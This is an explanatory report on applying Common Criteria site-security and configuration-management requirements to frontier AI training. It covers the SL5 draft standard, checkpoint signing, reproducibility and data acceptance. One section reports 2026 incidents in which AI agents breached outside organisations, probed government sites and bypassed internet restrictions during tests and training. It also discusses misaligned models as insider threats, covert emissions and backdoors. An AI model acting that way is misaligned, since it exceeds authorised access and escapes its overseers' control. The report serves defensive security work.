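The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, under the catalogue, two people must approve certain actions, which the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations involving protected models and their cryptographic keys, and add that one of the two people must hold the highest staff clearance when the operation involves weights.

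#### The attacker and the protected models

The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years to work, and a budget of up to $1 billion. A smartcard evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 assumes a strong attacker, but the CC scale has no higher component to distinguish a well-equipped laboratory from an operation of this size. An ST that relied on AVA_VAN.5 alone would probably understate the threat.

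The developer decides which models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need SL5 protection. The draft also protects AI research, software, inputs and outputs, and it aims for integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Its main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, where a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale to customers. The SL5 network therefore has no publicly accessible systems, so the developer could not serve customers over the internet from it.

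#### Network and code

The SL5 network may connect several buildings but has no link to any outside network. Within it, weight enclaves hold the covered models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including those for training and fine-tuning. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and limits on outgoing data make it impractical to extract a whole model over the network.

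Only approved and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Researchers cannot open an interactive coding session there, so to try a small change they must write it elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and then send it in. The rest of the network allows quicker experiments, including ones that AI models write and run in confined environments.

This design would considerably shorten the hypothetical developer's site list. It would no longer include homes, because every point of access to the network must be inside a protected zone. The cloud tenancy could remain only if the cloud company rebuilt it to the same standard. The testing firm would have to send its staff to one of the developer's protected offices.

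#### Zones and staff

Any area with a network path to protected information is a Red Zone, and all other areas are Black Zones. Red Zones follow the applicable parts of the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from escaping. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores protected material.

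The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of weights. All staff complete a long background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and candidates for the top two levels also have interviews, which are then verified. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

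Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. If every access point is in a Red Zone, every researcher who uses the network must either hold the clearance meant for weight custodians or have an escort all day. With 300 researchers on the network, the developer would need a very large number of cleared staff or escorts. A later version could solve this with an intermediate zone for staff who never handle the weights.

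The authors also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against such an attacker, and suggest that it may need government help. A 2026 presidential memorandum may lead to such help. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, it directs American defence, energy and intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and includes personnel vetting among the forms of assistance. This might not settle how to screen employees who are not American citizens, which the authors also leave open.

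#### Accelerators

An accelerator is normally installed in a host, an ordinary computer that feeds it data. The weights should stay secret even if an attacker takes over the host. The draft therefore requires accelerators in an enclave to hold their own keys, block the host from reading protected memory, encrypt data that passes between chips and run only signed code. They must also resist physical tampering, because weights are unencrypted inside the chip while it computes.

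Current hardware does not do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor and is not controlled by the accelerator itself. The usual commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. Chip makers must build such features into the silicon, so a developer that wants them has to negotiate for them years before buying the chips. On delivery, the developer must test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

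The requirement that accelerators support attestation could improve on an ordinary site audit. Attestation produces a signed report of the code and configuration that a machine is running. The developer must check these reports continuously and keep a tamper-evident log. An evaluator could use the log to see what ran in an enclave months before her visit, if the chip maker's keys and design are sound.

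### Compared with the site requirements

The last column of the table gives the SL5 draft's position relative to the MSSR.

| Subject | MSSR for chip sites | SL5 Standard v0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Two lines of defence, one of which holds until guards arrive | Continuous enclosure, shielding and fixed alarm response times | Stricter |
| Entrances | Two forms of identification and, typically, a mantrap in high security areas | Mantrap and several forms of authentication at every Red Zone entrance | Agrees, with less choice |
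| Two-person rule | Recommended for critical and very critical material | Required throughout Red Zones and for weight operations | Stricter |
| Network | Separate development network, with firewalls allowed | No connection to outside networks | Stricter |
| Remote access | Forbidden for critical material | Allowed only from another Red Zone | Agrees for the most secret material, otherwise stricter |
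| Staff checks | In proportion to the information handled | Five levels with set intervals for repeat checks | Stricter |
| Scrap and old drives | Traceable destruction, with examples of fragment sizes | No control of its own, so the underlying catalogue applies | Missing |
| Outside check | An evaluator visits and reports | The company certifies its own facility | Missing |

Most of the stricter entries follow from assuming a stronger attacker. A chip company that adopted them all would spend heavily on threats its customers may not face. The missing disposal control is easier to excuse in a partial draft, but a cluster wears out many drives and accelerators, which the repair company on the hypothetical site list would collect. A developer using version 0.1 today should take disposal rules from an existing standard.

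The MSSR requires a developer to justify each deviation, but the SL5 draft often lets the organisation decide details for itself, such as which further actions need two people. This flexibility suits an early draft, but two companies could both claim to follow it while having very different levels of protection.

### No work units, evaluator or verdict

The larger difference is that the SL5 draft has no method for deciding whether a site complies. It contains controls and guidance but no counterpart to the CEM's work units, and it does not define how many shortcomings a site may have before it fails.

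The signed-code rule, for example, has no work units that specify how an evaluator should check it. One might require the evaluator to ask staff to run a harmless unsigned program in an enclave, then confirm that the accelerator refuses it and that the log records the attempt. Another might require the evaluator to pick three signed programs at random and trace each one back to its test results and the people who approved it. Without instructions like these, one reviewer might run the test while another only reads the policy.

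Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits each facility. That person reports to the same management that wants the next training run to start on time. Thiergart and colleagues recognise the problem and list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

A CC evaluation could supply much of what the draft lacks. The developer could write a security objective for its development environment, cite SL5 controls in its ALC_DVS.2 justification, and have a laboratory examine those controls with the usual work units. This would give the SL5 controls the role the MSSR has for smartcards. The developer would first have to replace every open parameter with a fixed value, because an evaluator cannot check an unspecified limit. The certifying body would also have to accept an objective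 aimed at preventing theft.

Other organisations have begun to fill parts of the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June, gives auditors procedures for assessing controls in model development and training environments. The procedures are written for the Alliance's own controls, so an auditor would have to adapt them to check an SL5 site. NIST is developing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems separately from the Task Force. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), the ISO working group for the CC, recommended a first working draft on evaluating AI functionality. Judging by its title, the draft concerns what an AI product does, and a method for auditing the site where a developer trains it would be a separate project.

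### Secrets outside the cluster

Even a perfect enclave would not stop a researcher from telling a rival about a training technique that saves months of work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the 2024 framework to such knowledge. They identified 44 ways to obtain it and defined five insight security levels, which supplement the levels for weights.

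Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence gathering as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, limiting how many people and systems hold a complete insight. At the two highest levels, this could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions affect daily conversation and not just one set of servers. A company might therefore choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

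ALC_DVS would protect little of this knowledge, because a thief who learns a faster way to train a model gains a commercial advantage but no obvious means of attacking the released product. The hypothetical developer could leave its most valuable research ideas out of its ALC_DVS confidentiality policy without breaking any rule, unless the ST stated an objective for them.

In February 2026, RAND also published more general advice for developers, security experts and policy staff, the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). Its chapter on development, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends isolating training environments, giving people only the access they need, checking model code and test data for tampering, and watching the training loss (the model's measured error) for signs of poisoned data. An evaluator would recognise most of these measures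 from ALC_DVS. Watching the loss is specific to machine learning and could give the evaluator a useful record to sample, although a careful attacker might leave the loss almost unchanged.

### The levels that developers meet

SL5 is a target for frontier developers. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the Task Force, judges that current best practice falls short of SL5 and expects that, on the present path, companies will begin to automate AI research before they reach it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more positive about the lower insight levels, and think that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" similar measures.

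Neither assessment is a developer's statement about its own sites. The SL5 draft's acknowledgements list staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the draft says that being listed does not imply endorsement, and it does not mean that their employers comply. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of the AI research training programme MATS, describes work with frontier developers on mock SL5 data centres. Such mock-ups can show which controls are workable, but they do not protect real weights.

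A developer that states a security level should specify the scale, because similar numbers on two scales need not mean similar protection. Many companies use their own scales, and RAND noted in 2024 that these are often based on the attackers a model should withstand, as RAND's own levels are. The developer should also identify the sites and models covered, because it could protect its main cluster at SL4 and keep older checkpoints in a cloud account at SL2. To get a CC site certificate, it would at least have to name the site.

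### When the model is also a threat

ALC_DVS is based on the assumption that the product under development is passive. A chip layout, for example, stays where an engineer saves it unless a person or a person's program moves it. The confidentiality and integrity policies reflect this assumption by listing only staff. An AI model in training, however, may run programs, search for information and use other tools, and in 2026 several models did so in ways their developers had not authorised.

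In July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press (2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). On September 20, an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot during a training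 run, according to the Press Trust of India (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

The companies responded mainly by stopping work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

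Both companies have also promised to admit embedded outside evaluators, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. That pledge comes closest to what Common Criteria would require, because it puts an outsider on site. Its value will depend on what the evaluators may inspect and whether they can report a failure. Without a written method or a certifying body to answer to, they would depend heavily on the company's cooperation.

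Many site controls do nothing against a model that misbehaves. Fences and mantraps don't help because the model is already inside, and criminal records checks apply only to people. Network isolation, limited permissions and protected logs still help, whether the unauthorised action comes from an employee or a model. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat, and observe that defences against states address much of the same danger. They also justify shielded equipment racks partly on the grounds that an advanced model might use electromagnetic emissions to communicate.

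However, version 0.1 leaves mitigations specific to misaligned AI to future revisions. This creates a gap in the staff clearance rules. At SenL-5, a custodian must have a second person present because either of them might be dishonest. If a model proposes a change to the training code and another copy of the same model reviews it, both may share the same flaw, so the second approval may add little protection. A developer that lets models do such work would need a rule on whether a model can count as one of the two people, and version 0.1 has no such rule.

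A developer could address part of the problem today by naming the unfinished model in the Security Target as a possible source of attack. Its development security documentation would then have to list what the model can read, change and contact during each stage of training, as it does for staff. An evaluator could compare that list with the actual permissions on the cluster and ask for the record of every refused request. If the list allowed no outside connections and the record showed hundreds of attempts in one week, she would have good reason to ask who noticed them and how they responded.

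## A training run's checkpoints under configuration management

Configuration management covers what authorised people and programs do to a model in training, while site security keeps unauthorised ones away from it. With good records, an evaluator could trace the released model back to the code, data and settings that produced it, the people who approved each change, and the earlier versions that still exist.

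Suppose the developer with the two leased halls trains a model with one trillion weights (also called parameters). The main run lasts 90 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. Several shorter stages, known as post-training, then train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The numbers and records in this example are illustrative, and how the standard applies to them is again an inference.

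### From labels to audit trails

The five components of the capabilities family (CMC) build on one another. The names below come from Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022), and the last column is a guess at what this developer would show an evaluator.

| Component | What it adds | What the developer might show |
|---|---|---|
| CMC.1, labelling | A unique reference for the TOE, used consistently | The model reports the same version number as the ST and the user guide |
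| CMC.2, use of a configuration management system | A documented way to identify every item and mark superseded versions | Each checkpoint has its own identifier |
| CMC.3, authorisation controls | A configuration management plan, and controls that allow only authorised changes | Only named staff can change the run's settings |
| CMC.4, production support, acceptance and automation | Automated controls and production, and rules for accepting new or changed items | A script assembles the run from approved files, and tests decide whether a checkpoint moves to the next stage |
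| CMC.5, advanced support | A separate person to accept each item, an automatic audit trail, and automatic tracing of a change's effects | The system lists every checkpoint that a faulty file affected |

The label should let customers identify the product when they buy or use it, but a hosted model often keeps one product name while its components change. The developer might edit the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation) or replace a safeguard classifier (a smaller model that screens requests and answers). Common Criteria permits a reference that combines those of the components, so the developer could publish separate version numbers for the weights, the classifiers and the prompt. Customers can sometimes check such a label from outside. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's outputs to detect whether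 the provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version.

The rule on authorised changes is written for changes made by people. In training, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts a trillion weights at every step, and nobody could approve each adjustment. A sensible reading is that the developer authorises the run's code, data and settings, and that the resulting updates need no further approval. Manual changes during the run, such as lowering the learning rate, skipping a batch of data or installing a different type of accelerator, do need approval.

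An evaluator samples every type of operation in the records, including deletions and returns to an earlier version. Such returns are common in training. If the model's measured error jumps at hour 1,000, staff may restart from hour 980 with new settings, and the run will then have two different checkpoints for hour 1,000. The record should give the reason for the restart, who approved it, when it happened, and which items it affected. With 2,160 checkpoints, the evaluator might sample a few dozen routine ones and examine every restart, because she needs to establish that the configuration management system works, not find every small error.

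The methodology also calls for acceptance checks when an item first enters the system, when it moves to the next phase of development, and after it is transferred between sites. The last checkpoint of the main run would need a check before post-training begins, and another if the developer sends it to the cloud tenancy. Under CMC.5, the person who accepts an item cannot be the one who developed it. A checkpoint has no single author, but the developer could bar everyone who ran the training from accepting the result and have the post-training team decide.

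Automatic tracing would be especially useful in a long run. Suppose someone discovers on day 60 that a data file read on day 35 was corrupt. All of the checkpoints saved since day 35, about 600, are suspect. A system that records which files the run had read by each hour could immediately list those checkpoints and identify the last clean one. A spreadsheet could in principle do the same, but according to Common Criteria's corrections to the 2022 text, the number of items alone can make changes difficult to control without automated tools. CMC.5 also depends on ALC_DVS.2, so a developer who claims CMC.5 must justify its site security in writing.

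### The configuration list

The scope family (CMS) determines what goes on the list. The right-hand column gives the lowest CMS level that would probably require each item.

| Item | How the list identifies it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, as a complete product | Product name and version | CMS.1 |
| Security target and other evaluation evidence | Document number and revision | CMS.1 |
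| Final weights | Hash of the file manifest | CMS.2 |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads | Version and hash | CMS.2 |
| Safeguard classifiers | Version and hash of each one's weights | CMS.2 |
| System prompt | Revision number and hash | CMS.2 |
| Training code | Commit identifier from version control | CMS.3 |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size | Hash of each settings file, with the hours it applied | CMS.3 |
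| Data manifest, which lists the training files | Hash | CMS.3 |
| Random seeds | The numbers themselves | CMS.3 |
| Post-training stages | Starting checkpoint, code, data and result of each stage | CMS.3 |
| Security flaw reports | Report number and status | CMS.4 |
| Container image, which packages the training software and its libraries | Hash | CMS.5 |
| Accelerators, drivers and firmware | Model and version, with dates of replacement | CMS.5 |
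| Test software | Version and settings | CMS.5 |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Hour, branch and manifest hash | Unclear |

CMS.3 adds the implementation representation, the counterpart of source code, to the configuration list. For a model, this could be the weights, since the servers use them directly, or the code, data and settings that produced them. The choice determines what counts as production, which the methodology defines as everything that turns the implementation representation into a deliverable product. Production is an afternoon of compressing and packaging files if the implementation representation is the weights, but includes the whole 90-day run if it is the code, data and settings.

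The table uses the second reading because evaluators examine source code to understand the product, and nobody can understand a trillion numbers by reading them. The first reading would make compliance much cheaper, but it would also leave the code and data off the list until CMS.5, which covers development tools, and perhaps even then.

An intermediate checkpoint is neither part of the released product nor source that someone wrote, so the required list of configuration items does not clearly cover it. However, a change to it could carry forward into the final model. The methodology allows a configuration management plan to cover objects beyond the required list, and a careful developer would include every checkpoint.

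From CMS.2 upwards, the list must also name the developer of each security-relevant item if more than one developer was involved. This would show, for example, that the tokenizer came from an open-source project or that another company trained a classifier. CMC.5 also requires the system to mark which items make up the security functions. The classifiers belong in that group. If the ST also relies on the model's own refusals, the weights belong there too, and the developer has to treat post-training as a matter of security as well as product quality.

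### Thirty petabytes

A checkpoint holds the 2 terabytes (TB) of weights and the optimiser's state, which in this example takes 12 bytes per parameter. Commonly, four of those bytes hold a more precise copy of the weight, and the other eight hold two running averages that guide the next update.

- Weights: 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB
- Optimiser state: 1 trillion × 12 bytes = 12 TB
- One checkpoint: 14 TB
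- One an hour for 90 days: 90 × 24 = 2,160 checkpoints
- All of them: 2,160 × 14 TB = 30,240 TB, or about 30 petabytes (PB)

The optimiser state is as sensitive as the weights because it contains its own copy of every weight. A thief who took only the optimiser files would have the complete model. A confidentiality policy that applied looser rules to those files than to the weights would therefore leave a full copy of the weights easier to steal.

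Few developers would want to keep 30 PB of checkpoints for one run. This developer might keep the last 48 hourly checkpoints in case of a failure and one per day from earlier in the run. By the end of the run, that would be 136 checkpoints, or about 1.9 PB. The developer should also keep the checkpoints on both sides of any restart, the starting point of each post-training stage, and any checkpoint that appears in test results. Without the checkpoints in test results, an evaluator could read that one passed a safety test but be unable to examine it.

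Once the run is over and the hourly copies have been deleted, the developer has 90 daily checkpoints left of the 2,160 the system created. The 2,070 deleted checkpoints correspond to scrap chips, which a secure site must destroy traceably. They are arguably more dangerous than scrap chips, because a broken chip reveals part of a design while a recovered checkpoint still works. The list should therefore keep an entry for each deleted checkpoint, with its hash, the date of destruction, the person or program responsible, and the location of every copy. The developer should be able to produce all 2,070 destruction records.

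Deleting a file from a large storage system often removes only the reference to it, and copies may survive in back-ups, in caches or on a failed drive awaiting repair. The developer could encrypt each checkpoint with its own key and later destroy that key, making every encrypted copy unreadable. This fails if somebody has already copied the key or the decrypted files, so access records for the keys matter as much as those for the checkpoints.

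Every checkpoint the developer stores is another copy that could be stolen, but if the developer deletes one, nobody can examine that stretch of the run again. Hashes ease this conflict because the developer can keep them for all 2,160 checkpoints using almost no storage.

### Binding a checkpoint to its record

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the software saves each checkpoint as 2,000 files of 7 gigabytes each, it can compute a hash for every file and write the names and hashes into a manifest small enough to email. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest.

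Hashing has to keep up with the run. A single process that hashes a gigabyte per second would need almost four hours for a 14 TB checkpoint, and the run would save three more checkpoints in that time. A hundred such processes working in parallel would finish in under two and a half minutes.

Standard tools for signing models already exist. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced software that signs and verifies models of any format and size. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, later turned the software's signature format into a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The person verifying a model can also specify whose signature to expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* demonstrates, so verification would fail if someone else had signed it. OpenSSF observes that different teams generally train and deploy a large model. The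 deploying team could therefore refuse to load any weights without a valid signature from the training team.

The tools also support a public append-only log. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software's documentation, this makes signing events discoverable. That could be a drawback for a secret training run, because entries might reveal that the run exists and when it started. OMS permits the developer to use its own keys and a private log instead, but the developer could then rewrite the log. Giving the evaluator a single hash of the log each day would prevent this without disclosing anything else.

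A signed manifest binds a checkpoint's files to one another and to the signer, but it does not record how the run produced them. The software's documentation describes signed model information as a future use of the format. A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed extending the method to datasets and associated files, with all the hashes in one manifest, which would be close to a signed configuration list. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* offers another format, with separate credentials for models and training datasets.

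SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds, addresses the missing history through provenance, a statement that links a file's hash to the system that built it and to the inputs. For the hour-500 checkpoint, the statement could contain the hashes of the hour-499 checkpoint, the code, the container image and the settings, and the range of training data read during that hour. Each statement would identify the previous checkpoint, forming a chain from the released weights back to the random initial weights. An evaluator could follow the chain past deleted checkpoints because their hashes would remain in the statements, but she could not compare those hashes with the files.

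SLSA's stricter levels require the build platform to generate the provenance statement, so that the person who started the build cannot forge it. In this example, the cluster's control software would sign the statement with a key that researchers cannot access. This protects against a dishonest researcher, but much less against a dishonest company, which controls both the cluster and the key.

### What a valid signature leaves open

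The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* claims only that a verified model has not changed "after training". If someone poisoned the data on day 20, every later checkpoint would be affected but could still have a valid signature. The signature would also be valid if an administrator altered the weights in memory just before the software computed the hashes.

A signature also cannot show that the training was sound. The developer might have chosen bad data, stopped too early or rewarded the model for deceiving its testers, and then signed an accurate record of those choices. The record would help an investigator find the cause afterwards, but only someone who examined the data, the code and the model's behaviour could have noticed the problem in advance. A signature cannot reveal theft either, because a stolen copy verifies as well as the original.

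HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the signing project, asks whether users still need to scan signed models. They probably do, because the signature also covers any malicious code that entered the model file before signing. HiddenLayer also reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting OMS. Both distribute finished models, so their adoption is not evidence that any frontier developer signs its internal checkpoints.

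### Training as a development tool

The tools and techniques family (ALC_TAT) requires development tools that "yield consistent and predictable results". Under TAT.1, the documentation must define every statement and option that the developer uses. The methodology lists phrases for evaluators to look for, such as "implementation dependent" or a warning that a construct's effect is undefined. If a mostly well-defined language has some problematic constructs, the evaluator records an inconclusive verdict and then checks whether the developer's use of them in the source code introduces vulnerabilities.

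Software for training models contains constructs of this kind. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that deep learning frameworks' own documentation lists operations whose results can vary between runs. An evaluator would probably start with an inconclusive verdict and look for those operations in the training code. A slight difference in rounding is unlikely to count as a vulnerability by itself, so the developer could still pass.

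TAT.2 adds implementation standards, which should explain how to avoid problematic constructs and unwanted behaviour introduced by the tools. File-naming rules are not enough. For this run, a useful standard might require deterministic settings where available, forbid changing library versions during the run, and require staff to replace failed accelerators with ones of the same model.

These measures would make the arithmetic predictable without making the result understandable. An evaluator can use a programming language's manual to predict what a line of code will do, but no manual explains how a paragraph of training data will affect the finished model. If the data counts as part of the implementation, a strict evaluator could conclude that training fails TAT.1 however carefully the developer documents its software. If only the training code counts, the developer can pass, but the evaluation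 would not cover most of what determines the model's behaviour. A certifying body would have to decide which interpretation applies before the first evaluation.

### Recording and regenerating the model

The development artifacts family (ALC_TDA) covers evidence from the moment of production. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), which summarizes changes in the current edition, describes the family as requiring artifacts that help determine whether the development process is trusted.

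TDA.1 requires a list of every element that went into the product, recorded when the developer generated it. Files with the same name but different contents need different identifiers, so the two checkpoints for hour 1,000 would each need their own. The developer must protect the list against unauthorised changes, and a digital signature is acceptable under the methodology. The evaluator traces the product back to the list using the developer's procedure.

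The timestamp requirement suits training less well. The list must be older than the finished product, by an interval that fits the normal build process. Software may take only minutes to build, and nothing changes during that time. During a 90-day training run, staff may adjust the settings, install new drivers and restart the run several times, so a list made on the first day would be wrong by the end. The developer could solve this by using the chain of provenance, which would provide a new signed list for each checkpoint.

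TDA.2 requires the list to match the configuration list under CMS.3. If an engineer added a small data file by hand on day 50, the production record would include it and the configuration list would not. The mismatch would expose the addition even if the file had no noticeable effect on the model.

TDA.3 requires the developer to regenerate the product from another copy of the recorded elements. This is the hardest requirement to apply to a model, because on the reading adopted here it means another 90 days on the cluster. The two products may differ, but the developer must explain any functional differences, and the evaluator checks that the explanation accounts for every visible difference. For software, the evaluator can find these differences by comparing the files byte by byte.

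Two trained models might differ in almost every one of their trillion weights. The developer could attribute all the differences to rounding and run the same tests on both models to show that they behave alike. But tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the differences could include a backdoor that responds to one secret phrase. An evaluator would have good reason to reject the explanation unless the developer could show that rounding was the only cause.

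CMC.5 is less demanding than TDA.3 because the evaluator can watch a complicated production process on site instead of repeating it, or rely on documents if production has not started. She could visit the cluster during the run, see the control software start from approved files, and watch it save a checkpoint. A developer unwilling to pay for a second run could therefore claim CMC.5 with TDA.2 and leave out TDA.3.

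### Why two runs differ

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Accelerators split long sums into parts and combine the partial sums in an order that can vary from run to run.

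*Reproducible by Seed?* identifies further causes in training software, including automatic selection among algorithms. It also cites Summers and Dinneen, who showed that changing a single bit in a model's initial parameters produced a vastly different final model. Small differences can evidently grow during training, so the developer cannot assume a second run would end close to the first.

Recording the random seed does not guarantee that a training run can be reproduced exactly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), post-training runs with the same base model, seed and division of work between processors were not bit-identical when no determinism setting was switched on. The configuration list should therefore record the determinism settings as well as the seeds.

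*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews more encouraging evidence. Chen and colleagues recorded the random choices in training, patched the sources of variation, and exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. The American Software Engineering Institute argues that people overstate the problem, and that careful control of seeds and parallel processing makes it an ordinary engineering problem. PyTorch, a widely used framework, has settings that can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but it does not generally guarantee identical results across accelerator types or framework versions.

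These views are compatible because exact repetition can be possible but too slow or expensive to be practical. A frontier run uses thousands of processors in parallel, and making them combine results in a fixed order may slow them down. The same review cites a 2025 survey that identifies retraining cost as a particular constraint for large language models. Chen and colleagues showed that exact repetition can be achieved, but a developer might not accept the delay on a 90-day run.

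The finished model's answers can also vary. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), identical weights, prompts and software can give different outputs on different types or numbers of processors, even when the model always chooses the most probable next word. The number of requests the server handles together also affects the output. The paper's method gave bit-identical results in the model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications) on three generations of NVIDIA hardware. A complete model has other operations, so this removes only part of the variation.

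If an evaluator fails to reproduce a test result, that is weak evidence that the model has changed. The evaluator should first check the hash of the weights, since an unchanged file always gives the same hash. The test record should also state the type and number of processors and the number of requests in each batch.

### Checking part of a run

An evaluator can test the record of a training run without repeating the whole run. She picks an hour, loads the checkpoint from the start of that hour, repeats the training with the recorded code and data, and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end of the hour. This is the basic idea behind the proposals known as proof of learning. Repeating 20 random hours would take less than 1% of the full run's computing time.

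Random sampling would catch widespread tampering much more reliably than it would catch a brief intervention. If someone had altered 216 of the 2,160 hours, a random sample of 20 would include at least one altered hour about 88% of the time. If someone had altered only one hour, the chance would be below 1%. The evaluator should therefore also check hours that look unusual, such as those around restarts and sudden changes in the measured error.

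The comparison also needs a tolerance unless the repeated hour matches exactly. If the tolerance is too tight, rounding differences cause honest runs to fail, and if it is too loose, an attacker can hide a small change within it. Deterministic settings on the original type of hardware would allow a tolerance close to zero, which is another reason for the developer to accept some loss of speed. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would avoid both sampling and tolerances, but generating one adds so much computation that it seems impractical for a run of this size.

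The evaluator could check the hours of training that nobody reruns by comparing attestation reports with the container image on the configuration list. The reports would not reveal poisoned data, because the approved software would process it like any other data.

These checks depend on which checkpoints the developer keeps. Under the example's retention plan, an evaluator who arrives after the run finds only daily checkpoints, so each check would take 24 hours of cluster time, and 20 checks would take 20 days. It would be better for her to choose which hours to check during the run, after the developer has given her the hashes and before it deletes the files. The methodology allows evaluation in parallel with development. Keeping the checkpoints at the start and end of each of 20 chosen hours would add at most 40 checkpoints, or 560 TB, and the developer could destroy them once the checks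 were complete.

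## A training-data pipeline and the acceptance of outside material

Signed checkpoints and attestation can establish which files a training run read, but people outside the developer's organization wrote most of the text in those files. Under Common Criteria, training data could count as source code, a development tool or an imported part. The classification determines what the developer must control and the assurance level at which each requirement begins.

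### Source code, tool or part

The standard does not discuss training data, so every entry in the table is an inference from the wording of the configuration management families.

| Reading | Why it fits | What the developer must control | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Data determines how the model behaves, as code does for a program | Every file, and who may change it | EAL3 (CMS.3) |
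| Development tool | Data shapes the model but does not ship with it, like a compiler | The version and settings of each dataset | EAL5 (CMS.5) |
| Imported part | Outsiders made it, and the developer builds it in | Who accepts each delivery, and by what criteria | EAL4 (CMC.4) |

Treating the corpus as a tool is the least convincing reading, because a different corpus produces a different model, while a compiler has a manual and does the same job for every program. It is also the most convenient reading for a developer, since at EAL4 the whole corpus could stay off the configuration list.

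Treating training data as source code reflects how much the data matters, but it assumes that the people who write the data answer to the developer. An engineer needs permission to change a line of training code, whereas a website's owner can change a page at any time and may never have heard of the developer.

The imported-part reading works better here because it focuses on when material enters the pipeline. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes a similar view, comparing external data to hardware components because both can carry attacks from further up the supply chain. Elsewhere it treats poisoned data as malicious code, so it does not settle the classification. The composition family, ALC_COMP, is little help, because atsec describes it as a check on the evaluated version of a component, and data from the web has not been evaluated.

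Training data is probably best treated as an imported part when it arrives and as part of the implementation once someone has accepted it. Its manifest then belongs on the configuration list beside the training code. Protecting the accepted data requires no new principle, because the Joint Interpretation Library already includes development tools and customer-supplied data used to make a product among a site's assets.

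### One batch from the web to the training job

Suppose the developer with the 90-day run downloads 40 million web pages in one week. The numbers and job titles below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Record an evaluator would ask for | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A crawler downloads 40 million pages | Address, time and hash of each page, and the crawler's version | Head of data acquisition |
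| Staging | Detectors screen the pages on separate machines | Detector version and result for each page | Data security officer |
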